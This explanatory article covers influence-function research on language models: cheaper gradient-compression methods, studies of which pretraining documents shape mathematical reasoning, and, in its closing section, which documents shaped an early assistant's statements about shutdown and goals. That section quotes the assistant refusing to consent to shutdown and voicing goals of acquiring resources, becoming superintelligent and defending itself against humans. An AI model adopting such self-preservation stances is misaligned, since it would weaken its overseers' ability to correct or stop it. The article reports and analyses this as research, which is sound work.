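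They also compressed the query vectors with a faster, approximate version of the standard method, singular value decomposition (SVD). To measure how much the shortcuts reduced accuracy, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They scored 4,656 training examples for each of 32 queries and compared the results with those from a version of EK-FAC that used neither compression nor smaller blocks.

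| Shortcuts in use | Average correlation with the fuller version |
|---|---|
| Compressed query vectors (SVD) | 0.96 |
| Compressed query vectors (approximate SVD) | 0.96 |
| Approximate SVD, $A$ and $S$ in two blocks | 0.95 |
| Approximate SVD, $A$ and $S$ in four blocks | 0.93 |

They also compared their code with a public implementation on the same model. The scores correlated at 0.993, and on average the two shared about 47 of their top 50 documents.

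These correlations are high, but they cover whole rankings, and researchers usually read only the top documents. Ruis and colleagues examined the top 500 of 5 million documents, or 0.01%. On average, fewer than one document from that top 0.01% would appear in a test with 4,656 examples, or in the 500 random examples in Grosse and colleagues' check. Small errors that hardly affect the overall correlation could still change which documents appear at the top. The test model was also much smaller than the 35-billion-parameter model that needed the four-block version.

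### Breaking a score down by layer and token

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, each influence score is a sum of one contribution per layer. A document's gradient is also a sum over its tokens, so researchers can split the score again:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} q_\ell^\top\, (\hat{G}_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\, r_{\ell,t}.$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the query's negative gradient in layer $\ell$, $r_{\ell,t}$ is token $t$'s contribution to the gradient of the document's loss in that layer, and $\hat{G}_\ell$ is the layer's EK-FAC approximation.

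Grosse and colleagues applied the layer breakdown to the 500 most influential documents for each of 50 queries on the largest model. On average, influence was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers, but the distribution varied with the type of query. Influence was mainly in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When the researchers ranked documents by the middle layers alone, the top documents were related to the query in more abstract ways. The top document for the inflation query now discussed economic indicators such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, and no longer contained the words "Consumer Price Index". Many earlier studies used only the last layer to save time, which would miss connections like these.

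The token breakdown shows which part of a document matters, but it is only reliable at the level of a phrase or sentence. The contribution at one token depends on the text before it, through the activations, and on the text after it, through the gradients. It also reflects the prediction of the next token, so in a passage about President George Washington, the highlighted word is often "President", where the model predicts "George". Grosse and colleagues could not learn much from whether a single token's contribution was positive or negative.

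They also tried a more direct method, which estimates the effect of erasing a token either as an input or as something to predict. For a query stating that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen, the simple breakdown highlighted the word "of" in the top document. The erasure method identified "water" as the most influential input and "hydrogen" as the most influential prediction.

The researchers used this breakdown to help choose which documents to present, because documents whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked irrelevant. To measure how concentrated a document's influence was, they divided the square root of the sum of its squared token contributions by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the influence comes from one token and about 0.04 if it is spread equally over 512. They marked documents with a ratio above two thirds as spurious and usually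 left them out of their examples. If the contributing tokens all contribute equally, a document exceeds this cutoff only if its influence comes from one or two tokens.

Grosse and colleagues say they do not know whether these documents reflect errors in the method or real influence, but they list them, marked, in an appendix. Ruis and colleagues also reduced noise, by dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient and re-ranking the documents before reading the top ones. The examples shown in both studies therefore come from a cleaned ranking. The cleaning is reasonable, but it could make the top documents look more relevant than they would in the raw ranking.

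### How widely influence is spread

Most documents have almost no influence on a given query, and a few have much more than the rest. Grosse and colleagues scanned over 5 million documents and found that, for most queries, a power law best described the top 500 scores. Under a power law, the density of documents with score $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. For the shutdown reply, $\alpha$ was 2.28, so doubling the score cuts the number of documents above it by a factor of only about 2.4. A power law with an exponent below 3 has infinite variance, so a few extreme documents can dominate any sum of scores. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries they studied.

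In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is crude because it ignores negative scores. If many documents raise or lower the completion's probability at random, their effects largely cancel, but counting only the positive ones inflates the total and makes the top documents look less important than they are.

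Influence that is concentrated in this sense can still come from many documents, since the top 1% of a 5-million-document scan is 50,000 documents. For the largest model, scores stayed below 1 in all eight plotted queries and declined smoothly, with no document far above the rest. If the model had copied a reply from a single document, adding or removing that document should have changed the reply's probability substantially.

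The smallest model, with 810 million parameters, did have higher scores. One completion was an assistant's comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, in which Nickelback became the government's official band. A document about remixing a Nickelback song scored 2.57, enough to make the whole completion 13 times more likely. The influence came mostly from the words the two texts shared. For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues' example is a satire about Brexit on a Scottish island, which scored 0.096.

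However, a low score does not rule out memorisation. As a check, Grosse and colleagues took six famous passages that the assistant could complete from memory and searched unfiltered pretraining data for influential documents. In models of every size, the top 100 documents for these queries all contained nearly identical passages, so the method can detect obvious memorisation. But the scores varied widely. The top document for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top document for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, a book review that quotes the line in full, scored only 0.009.

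This is probably because the pretraining data contain the line many times, so the model already predicts it almost perfectly and one more copy changes little. A memorised sentence can therefore have a lower top score than an original one. In these results, the sign of memorisation is that the top documents repeat the completion almost word for word.

The assistant's ordinary replies did not look copied by that standard. Grosse and colleagues examined many of them, using the keyword-filtered documents because a copied source would share words with the reply. They found no clear case of a whole sentence, or the sequence of ideas in a whole paragraph, taken from a training document. The check with famous passages is easy, though, because such passages appear so often that even a small sample will include several copies. An unfiltered scan would probably miss a source that appeared only once.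 The researchers also allow that the model could have memorised text in subtler ways they could not detect.

### Cheaper methods from 2025 and 2026

With query batching, a researcher who thinks of a new question after the scan has to compute all the document gradients again. Storing the gradients would avoid this, but one uncompressed gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 62.4 gigabytes, so 5 million of them would need about 312 petabytes.

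Most recent methods therefore store a compressed gradient for each document. A layer's gradient combines its inputs with its output gradients. LoGra (2025) adds small layers to the network that compress these two separately, so it never builds the full gradient. If it reduced 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs to 64 numbers each, the layer's gradient would shrink from 64 million numbers to 4,096. TrackStar (2025) also compresses the two separately. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), it then estimates curvature from the compressed gradients of both documents and queries, which is in theory less faithful than EK-FAC. LoRIF (2026) saves more space by storing each compressed gradient as a product of smaller matrices.

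Grosse and colleagues doubted in 2023 that this kind of compression would work well. Dividing by the curvature makes most directions in parameter space about equally important, so there may be no small set of directions that captures most of the influence.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives a more encouraging answer. The method uses EK-FAC to select a large set of candidate directions, then finds the combinations of them along which the training gradients vary most. For each document, it stores only whether the gradient is positive or negative along each combination, plus one number per layer component for the overall size. Using one bit per combination lets the method keep many more combinations in the same amount of storage.

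For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, one setting of their method needed 115.6 kilobytes per document, or about 580 gigabytes for 5 million documents. Processing each document took about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 processor. At that rate, 5 million documents would take about two weeks, and later queries would not require recomputing the document gradients. LoGra took slightly longer in the same test.

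At equal storage, Heo and colleagues' rankings were closer to those of uncompressed EK-FAC than rankings from LoGra and other compression methods. For the largest model, accuracy was still improving at the largest storage size they tried, so the 2023 doubt was partly justified. They compared their scores with retraining only for GPT-2. For the OLMo models, they measured agreement with EK-FAC, which would not reveal errors in EK-FAC itself.

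Another way to save computation is to calculate influence on a smaller stand-in for the model. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces each weight matrix with a simpler one, chosen to change the influence scores as little as possible. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) extends the idea to pruning, which sets many weights to zero. Matlin and colleagues describe work in which researchers traced toxic outputs to pretraining tokens in a 160-million-parameter model, and the selected tokens also helped reduce toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters. A small stand-in is riskier for studying an assistant's self-descriptions. Grosse and colleagues found that as models grew, the influential documents shifted from matching words to matching themes, so a much smaller model could identify the wrong texts.

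*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing gradients for most documents. It calculates influence for a small set of examples and trains a text encoder with 68 million parameters to reproduce the rankings. The encoder turns any text into a short list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists is the influence estimate. The encoder was 35 times faster than running LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter target model and 18 times faster than running it on a smaller stand-in.

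In one test, the encoder searched for 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. It took about six minutes, including training, and came close to the accuracy of a gradient-based method that took 80 minutes. However, the scores it learns to imitate have no curvature term, and its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text it did not see in training. The drop seriously limits its use for tracing replies to pretraining data, which are extremely varied.

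These methods greatly reduce the computation needed for large searches, but they have mostly been tested on fine-tuning data. Heo and colleagues scored examples from the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2, using other examples from the same collection as queries. *Concept Influence* (2026) examines traits closer to an assistant's character. It traces sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a trait labelled "evil" to fine-tuning data in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the researchers used the scores to filter out harmful training examples, influence functions did worse than methods based on directions in the model's internal activations. None of these newer studies traces an assistant's statements about itself to pretraining text, and none uses a model as large as the 52-billion-parameter one from 2023.

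## Which documents influence mathematical reasoning

The pretraining documents that most influence a model's mathematical reasoning often show how to solve that kind of problem but seldom contain the answer to the specific question. Ruis and colleagues found this for two models and concluded that the models had learned procedures for simple mathematics instead of retrieving stored answers. Their evidence is strongest for slope problems and weakest for linear equations, and some of it reflects how the models lay out their answers.

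### Earlier examples from Anthropic

Grosse and colleagues had already looked at a few mathematics and coding queries. One came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In it, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out that she sold 72 altogether. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top five documents only repeated tokens such as "add", and the next was a legal text about the clips that secure an elevator car. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top document was a transcript of a trigonometry lesson, and the second contained a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls. Both show a calculation step by step, though neither contains the sum 48 + 24.

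Another query was a program for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The researchers replaced the variable names with letters such as A, B and C to remove clues about the program's purpose. The most influential document for the smallest model repeated those letters. For the largest model, the two most influential documents were a Python program with many if-else statements and a sorting program in Java. The third was a binary search in Java with ordinary variable names.

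These examples suggest that larger models draw on documents that use a similar method, but the examples are few, and Grosse and colleagues chose to show the third document for binary search because it was interesting. Ruis and colleagues used many more queries and compared them with factual questions.

### Choosing the questions

The two Cohere models are from the Command R series and were pretrained on the same data. For each model, Ruis and colleagues prepared 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 control questions, and ranked the same sample of 5 million documents for every question. They took the completions from fine-tuned versions of the models and the document gradients from the base models.

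Ruis and colleagues wanted reasoning tasks that the models could do reliably, so they kept only those on which a model got at least 80 of 100 test questions right. This left three tasks, with 20 questions each. They explain in their blog post that they had to restrict the numbers used in the questions to reach that accuracy.

| Task | Model | Example | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | (7 − 4) × 7 | Numbers from 0 to 20, positive answers |
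| Slope of a line through two points | Both | (41, 23) and (18, 92) | Numbers from 0 to 100 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 5x + 21 = 91 | Numbers from 0 to 100, positive answers, unknown always called x |

No answer was a fraction, and every prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The influence scores cover the whole completion, including the written steps.

The factual questions included the height of Mount Everest and the year the Beinecke Library opened. Each model answered half of its 40 questions correctly, so the researchers could also study failures of recall. Sixteen questions were the same for both models.

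The control questions look like the others but contain their own answers. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. Another describes a fictional planet whose tallest mountain is 29,029 feet high, the height of Everest, and asks how tall that mountain is. If a pattern appears for the slope questions but not for these controls, shared vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause.

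Completions differ in length, and a long one has more log-probability for a document to change. The researchers therefore divided each score by the completion's information content, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed:

$$\text{influence per nat} = \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)}{-\log p(z_c \mid z_p)}.$$

A completion with a log-probability of −40 contains 40 nats of information, so a document that scores 0.4 for that completion has an influence of 0.01 per nat.

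### One slope question and its top documents

One of the slope questions is about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The slope is the change in y, 92 − 23 = 69, divided by the change in x, 18 − 41 = −23, which gives −3.

For the 35-billion-parameter model, the most influential document for this question was a web page about a lunar eclipse in December 1946, as seen from an island in Kiribati. It has no apparent connection to slopes and shares few words with the query. Ruis and colleagues suspect its ranking is noise, because influence functions sometimes give high scores to unrelated documents with large gradients. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but they noticed seemingly irrelevant documents elsewhere in the larger model's rankings, which they did not see with the smaller model.

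The top 100 documents for the same question did include instructions for calculating a slope. This was true for all 20 of the larger model's slope questions and for 16 of the smaller model's 20. One such document from across the slope questions is a JavaScript function that takes two points and computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$ unless the line is vertical. Another is a multiple-choice exam question with that formula as the correct answer.

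Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents of this kind by hand, 7 with code and 13 with equations. In the smaller model's top-100 lists, 18 of them appeared a total of 38 times. In the larger model's lists, 8 of them appeared a total of 51 times, so the same few documents recurred across questions. The two models had 6 of the documents in common. The top 100 is 0.002% of the sample, so a handful of documents would be very unlikely to keep appearing there by chance.

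The researchers used Command R+, a more capable Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, to label the top 500 documents for each reasoning question. It chose labels from a list for each question-document pair. For the smaller model's slope questions, it labelled about 73% of the 10,000 pairs as similar arithmetic on similar numbers and 16% as code that calculates the slope between two numbers. For two-step arithmetic, the most common specific label was similar arithmetic on other numbers, at 47%.

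For linear equations, the most common label was mathematics that contains linear equations but doesn't solve them. Command R+ assigned this label more than five times as often as the one for mathematics that solves a linear equation, although it could assign the more common label twice to the same pairing. Documents that contain linear equations without solving them fit the description "procedural" less well.

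The labels are rough. The researchers discarded the one for explicit reasoning steps because Command R+ had applied it to almost every document. They also report only raw counts for the labels, with no counts from randomly chosen documents for comparison, so it is unclear how much more common these features are among the top-ranked documents.

### Documents that matter whatever the numbers are

To test whether the same documents help with every question on a task, Ruis and colleagues measured how strongly the 5 million scores for one query correlated with those for another.

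They emphasise that the correlations within a task are highly significant, with p-values below $4 \times 10^{-8}$. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the scores were really uncorrelated. With 5 million documents, though, even a negligible correlation is highly significant. A correlation of 0.003 would have a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, yet one set of scores would account for less than 0.001% of the variation in the other. The size of the correlations is therefore much more informative than their p-values.

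The average correlation between pairs of questions was 0.32 for the smaller model's slope questions, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation, and 0.16 for linear equations. For factual questions, it was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. Individual pairs varied widely, and some pairs of reasoning questions reached 0.96.

Ruis and colleagues also used a stricter test. For each task, they found the highest correlation between one of its questions and a query of another kind, then counted the pairs of questions within the task whose correlation exceeded it. For the larger model's slope questions, this threshold was 0.30.

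| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| Factual | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| Factual | 35B | None | 0% |

From this evidence, they concluded that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation for linear equations. They linked this to the larger model's weaker performance on that task, which it could do reliably only when the answer was positive and the unknown was called x.

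The correlations also hold only within each task. A document's influence on solving linear equations did not predict its influence on calculating slopes, although both require subtraction and division. In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues say they found no evidence that the models generalised from one kind of reasoning to another. The procedures are therefore narrow ones, such as how to calculate a slope.

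All these figures are Pearson correlations, which extreme values can dominate, and a few documents have much higher scores than the rest. A strong correlation could therefore come largely from a small number of documents that score very high or very low for both questions. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to them.

The two models' scores hardly correlate. Across the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered identically. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model relies on very different data, in line with the shift from shared words to shared themes that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models. Much of each ranking may instead reflect peculiarities of the particular model or errors in the approximation. The six slope documents in both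 models' top-100 lists show that the rankings overlap somewhat, at least near the top.

### Answers among the top documents

Laura Ruis began the project expecting the models to rely on answers they had already seen. The researchers looked for those answers in the top 500 documents for each question. They checked keyword matches in the top 100 by hand, had Command R+ examine all 500, and then checked its results. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

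The most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, they contained the answers to two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

The paper appears to give these percentages as shares of all the questions, but according to the blog post they are shares of the questions that a model answered correctly. The 55% and 30% are therefore 11 and 6 of 20 factual questions. This also explains why the paper gives 7.4% for the two reasoning questions, when two out of 40 would be 5%. Two out of 27 is 7.4%, which suggests that the smaller model answered 27 of its 40 reasoning questions correctly. The difference between 55% and 30% means little, because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure.

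Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample to check whether the answers to some reasoning questions were missing from it. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step in a document outside the top 500. For example, a forum post about a number puzzle contains 5 + 4 = 9, the first step of (5 + 4) × 2, and ranks 2,140th for that question. In another case, two documents together contained a complete answer. They ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million, so the second was among the documents estimated to lower the answer's probability most.

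Even when a highly ranked document contained an answer, the answer may not have been the reason for the document's influence. A page of exercises on the order of operations contains the step 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12, but it was also in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. By contrast, a pest-control page that gives the name for housefly larvae ranked sixth for the question about them and was not in the top 10 for any other question.

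This is good evidence against retrieval for two-step arithmetic. The evidence is much weaker for slopes and linear equations, where the researchers found only three answers to steps outside the top documents. Numbers up to 100 allow many more subtractions, most of which are probably rare in any sample of this size.

The missing answers are also limited evidence that the models didn't recall the sums. A model can give the year a library opened only by recalling it, yet no document in the top 500 contained the answer for 9 of the smaller model's 20 correct factual answers and 14 of the larger model's. The search therefore often misses the source of a fact the model must have recalled, and it could miss the source of a stored sum in the same way.

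Scoring whole completions adds to this problem. A document containing "92 − 23 = 69" would mainly affect the probability of the number 69, which is a small part of a slope solution that also states a formula, names both points and repeats the question. The document could strongly affect that number and still rank low for the whole completion. In a short answer about Mount Everest, the recalled fact makes up much more of the text. Scoring only the numbers the model had to calculate would be a more direct test of retrieval.

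### Less influence from each document

Ruis and colleagues tested whether the models relied heavily on a few documents, as they would if they were retrieving answers. They added up the influence per nat in different portions of each ranking, starting from the top. The totals were usually lower for reasoning questions than for factual ones, so each document contributed less per nat to reasoning.

The totals also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Luck partly determines whether the sample includes a document that strongly supports the answer to a factual question. It seemed to matter less for reasoning questions, as would be expected if many interchangeable documents taught the same method. Both patterns were clearer in the larger model.

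The control questions, even those that looked like reasoning questions, had higher and more variable totals than the reasoning questions did. Mathematical vocabulary alone therefore does not explain the low totals for reasoning.

The scores may instead be low because the calculation leaves out the attention layers. If worked solutions depend more on attention than factual answers do, their scores would be too low, whether or not the model retrieved anything. Ruis and colleagues leave this possible link to future work.

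### The role of code

Ruis and colleagues also compared the sources of the most influential documents with the makeup of the pretraining data. For reasoning questions, documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were more than ten times as common near the top of the influence ranking as in a random selection. In the top 50, they were 50 times as common for the smaller model and 62 times as common for the larger one. Code from other sources was about twice as common as expected in the top 50,000. For factual questions, code was less common than in the data as a whole, and Wikipedia was five to six times as common in the top 50.

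The bottom of the rankings, where documents make the completion less likely, looked almost the same as the top. Ruis and colleagues classified the documents that appeared most often at either end of the smaller model's reasoning rankings, and the great majority were code. The scores therefore show that code strongly affects these completions, but not that the effect is mostly helpful. They do not know what distinguishes the helpful code from the harmful code.

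StackExchange was also overrepresented for the controls, which require no reasoning, so its prominence could partly reflect the style of the questions and answers. Material from the research archive arXiv was much less overrepresented for the controls than for the reasoning questions. The researchers therefore suggest that arXiv's influence may have more to do with reasoning itself.

Experiments that measure performance give stronger evidence that code helps. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding code to pretraining improved reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that looked up worked solutions while answering. Solutions to coding problems helped more than a similar number of solutions to mathematics problems, even on a mathematics competition. One suggested reason is that code solutions demonstrate general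 habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, considering cases separately and checking the result. A mixture of mathematics, code and science worked better still for mathematics and coding. The model read these solutions when answering and was not trained on them, so the experiment shows that code can contain useful procedures, but not that models learn them from code in pretraining.

### Procedure or format

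The most serious objection to the correlations is that they could come from shared formatting and wording rather than a shared method. Two slope solutions tend to have the same headings, line breaks and stock phrases, and a document could make all of these more likely without teaching the model anything about slopes.

Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting explains some of the correlation. Two slope solutions from the larger model differed only in their numbers, and the scores had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the smaller model used the same formula and reached the same answer, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55.

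The controls show that a shared topic is not enough to give questions similar influence scores. The smaller model's answer to the control about a slope of −22 restates that a slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. But the control's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the real questions.

This comparison does not fully separate procedure from format, because the control answers lack the layout of a worked solution. Comparing controls that share a layout is a closer test. Two of them state the number of children on a bus or marbles in a jar and then ask for that number, and the model answered both with nearly the same sentence. Their correlation was 0.38, the highest for any control. Near-identical wording without calculation therefore produced a moderate correlation, well below the 0.89 for two slope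 solutions that differed only in their numbers. However, the control answers are single sentences, so they also have less text in common than the slope solutions do.

For arithmetic questions, shared numbers might also explain some of the correlation. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.96, had identical formatting, and both questions required subtracting 4 and then multiplying by 7. The steps gave different results, so the model could not have used the same stored answers for both. But documents that subtract 4 or multiply by 7 might help with both questions because they contain those specific operations, not because they show a general method.

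Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied format and task separately. They took questions from five benchmarks, including GSM8K, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats of three classes: true/false or yes/no, a choice among four options, and JSON (a structured data format). They then measured how closely the gradients of different examples aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

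After correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between examples from different benchmarks in the same class of format, and about zero between examples from the same benchmark in different classes of format. A school mathematics question with a true/false answer was therefore more similar to a true/false trivia question than to the same mathematics question answered in JSON. The pattern held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining onwards.

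This makes a format explanation for the slope correlations more plausible, but the studies differ in three important ways. Kim and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning examples with one another, which they note is different from measuring the influence of pretraining documents on a model's output. They also used gradients without the curvature correction, and Grosse and colleagues found that leaving it out gives very different top documents. Finally, the answers in Kim and colleagues' examples were a letter, a word or a short JSON entry, with no working. A slope solution contains both the formula and the calculation, so the gradient includes the procedure as well as the layout.

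Format does not explain the top documents as easily. A JavaScript function is laid out very differently from a numbered explanation in English, but it shares the calculation with the slope solutions. Format could therefore account for much of the correlation across 5 million documents, while the procedure helps determine which documents reach the top. To separate the two, researchers could have a model solve the same slope problem in several layouts, and different kinds of problem in the same layout, then compare the EK-FAC scores.

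### Documents too rare for the sample

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents that contain the answers, which their small sample might have missed. The top-ranked documents would then be the most influential in the sample but less influential than the ones it missed. If the full data contained 5 trillion tokens, for example, the sample would include only one document in 2,000, so a sum could appear in hundreds of documents without appearing in the sample.

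The researchers consider this unlikely, and give three reasons:

- The top documents are clearly relevant to the reasoning questions, while many documents in the sample that contain answers to steps have little influence.
- Scores correlate between questions on the same task, which rare documents with individual answers would not explain.
- The patterns do not appear for control questions that look similar but require no reasoning.

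They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, which is among the simplest and most common kinds of mathematics.

The first reason is strongest for two-step arithmetic, where the sample contained steps for most of the questions. It is weaker for slopes, because the researchers found so few of the relevant sums. The second and third show that the models learned something general from the documents in the sample. They do not rule out that a model follows a general method to set out the solution but recalls the result of each subtraction. Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence, not proof, and expect models to memorise answers that occur often enough in the training data.

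### More concentrated influence for reasoning

Contrary to what the researchers expected, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for factual answers, with the top-ranked documents accounting for a higher percentage of the total positive influence.

This is compatible with the lower influence per nat, because every document can have a lower score for a reasoning question while the top documents still account for a larger share of that question's total.

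The difference is also small. For each question, Ruis and colleagues fitted a power law to the top 500 scores, with score proportional to rank raised to an exponent. For questions that the larger model answered correctly, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. By those figures, the 500th document would have about 11% of the top document's score for a reasoning question and about 14% for a factual one. In the smaller model, the difference appeared only for correct answers and was even smaller.

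One possible explanation is that a model has to see a fact many times before memorising it, so a factual answer may depend on many repetitions. This would fit the search results, in which the answer to a factual question often appeared in several of the top 500 documents. For the question about Everest, the answer was in the documents ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh.

Noise is another possible cause. The question with the steepest ranking had the lunar eclipse page at the top. But Ruis and colleagues point out that noise should also affect factual questions, so it does not easily explain a difference between the two groups. Whatever the cause, the concentration of influence is a poor test of retrieval, since repeated memorisation and a general method can both spread influence over many documents.

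### From school mathematics to harder problems

The three tasks are far simpler than the mathematics that models do in 2026. Each needs only a few operations on small whole numbers and always uses the same method. A competition problem may require finding a method, trying several approaches and discarding the ones that fail. Knowing that a model can learn the slope formula from documents that state it is not enough to explain how it learns to choose between methods.

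More recent research has used harder problems, but mostly to study fine-tuning. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) used influence scores to decide which worked solutions to remove from a fine-tuning set. Within a family of models, this gave better results in mathematics than choosing solutions by how predictable their text was or by comparing their numerical representations. Influence scores can therefore identify useful examples of reasoning, but this does not show which pretraining documents taught the model to reason.

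Other recent results suggest that procedures can carry over between tasks more than Ruis and colleagues found. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on long solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The models improved on other reasoning tasks. Although Countdown uses only basic arithmetic, its solutions improved the models' mathematics more than a set of mathematics examples without long reasoning did. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar transfer from abstract procedural data at the start of training.

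These results do not directly contradict the lack of correlation between slopes and linear equations. The Countdown study measured performance after fine-tuning on thousands of long solutions, while Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect of single pretraining documents on short ones. Long solutions also give a model more opportunity to learn habits that apply to many problems. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* suggests that this transfer may require a base model with strong prior knowledge, which the models of 2024 may have lacked.

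## Which documents influence statements about shutdown, survival and goals

The pretraining documents that most influence an assistant's statements about shutdown and survival depend on the model's size. In the smallest model Grosse and colleagues studied (810 million parameters), the top documents share little with the statement beyond some of its words. In the largest (52 billion), many share its theme, including stories about machines with feelings and essays on the dangers of AI. The researchers concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training text rather than planning how to reach its goals. Their case for imitation is reasonable, but rankings of influential documents are weak evidence against planning.

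The study examines in detail four exchanges with an early version of the assistant. In three of them, the assistant spoke as an AI whose goals conflict with people's. It took on this role in many situations at the time, often adding a disclaimer that the role was unrealistic or unethical. In the fourth exchange, it turned down a bargain that would have made it less safe.

### The refusal to be shut down

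When a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, it refuses, writing that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning" and wants to do so "as long as possible". For the smallest model, the top-ranked documents are influential mostly because they share words with this reply. The first is a history of the Anglican Church in America, whose congregations had become used to "existing under their own authority". The second is a news report about an Israeli government described as having "no right to continue existing". The top ten also include an article on jobs that must adapt "to continue existing" and a report on arsenic "existing quietly underground" in Bangladesh.

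For the largest model, the most influential document is a scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Hal, a spaceship's computer, counts down to ignition while the crew prepares to leave. Hal enjoys working with human beings and is sorry that they cannot stay, and one astronaut suspects that the computer is lonely. In the second document, which doesn't involve AI, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake and is too weak to crawl away.

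Grosse and colleagues present these two alongside a third text, an account of chronic illness written as a quarrel between the writer's body, brain, bowels, depression and anxiety. This text was the top result in a separate search of keyword-filtered documents, so it is not in the main ranking. The researchers say all three share the theme of a desire to go on living or operating in the face of a possible farewell or death.

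The full top ten for the largest model is more mixed:

| Rank | Document | Most obvious link to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal counts down as the crew prepares to leave | A machine with humanlike feelings |
| 2 | A man close to death in a desert | Survival |
| 3 | Talking shapes discuss a one-dimensional world | Perhaps the word "exist" |
| 4 | A commentary on a US intelligence report about jihadists | "Dependence on the continuation of" |
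| 5 | A chatbot's scripted answers to questions about its emotions | A machine describing itself |
| 6 | Aliens consider whether to let humans "continue existing" | Survival, and the exact phrase |
| 7 | A digital assistant refuses to let its owner out to buy a takeaway | A machine defying a person |
| 8 | A car dealer loses a truck to a bankrupt customer | None |
| 9 | Internet users question an alien machine | A machine describing itself |
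| 10 | A legal argument that nobody can be forced to donate bone marrow | Consent |

Four of the ten documents feature a machine that talks, and two more concern survival. Grosse and colleagues describe the influential texts for this query as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves in a lifelike way, often with some desire for self-preservation. That description fits the list only loosely, since the chatbot script is not a story and its answers mostly deny having feelings ("I have no fear"). Two other documents match particular words in the reply, much as the smallest model's documents do, so the largest model's ranking includes both thematic matches and word matches.

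The Hal scene also resembles the assistant's reply less closely than it first appears to. The researchers write that Hal pleads with the crew to stay, but in the excerpt Hal only expresses regret and asks for their reasons. Grosse pointed out in his talk that Hal is not trying to prevent a shutdown in this scene. The scene and the reply both involve a machine that enjoys something and faces a parting.

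### Stated goals

Another user asks the assistant what its goals are. It answers that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire as many resources as possible "in order to survive and thrive", and defend itself against humans and other hostile agents.

For the smallest model, the document shown is a jumble of text about servers for the video game Minecraft, with a score of 0.229. It describes the aim of the game as gathering resources, surviving and defending yourself against "other hostile players". Although the text is about a game, its wording is close to the assistant's.

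For the largest model, the top document is an essay on the risks of superintelligent machines, with a score of 0.088. It argues that a machine with any fixed purpose will want to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the purpose if it is dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee would therefore have a reason to disable its off switch. Nearly all the other top documents for this query are also articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.

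The Hal scene gives an example of how a machine might behave, while these articles explain why a machine would behave that way. A model could learn from them that superintelligent machines are supposed to seek resources, or it could learn some of the reasoning behind that conclusion. A high influence score is consistent with the model having learned either one.

### A plan for making paperclips

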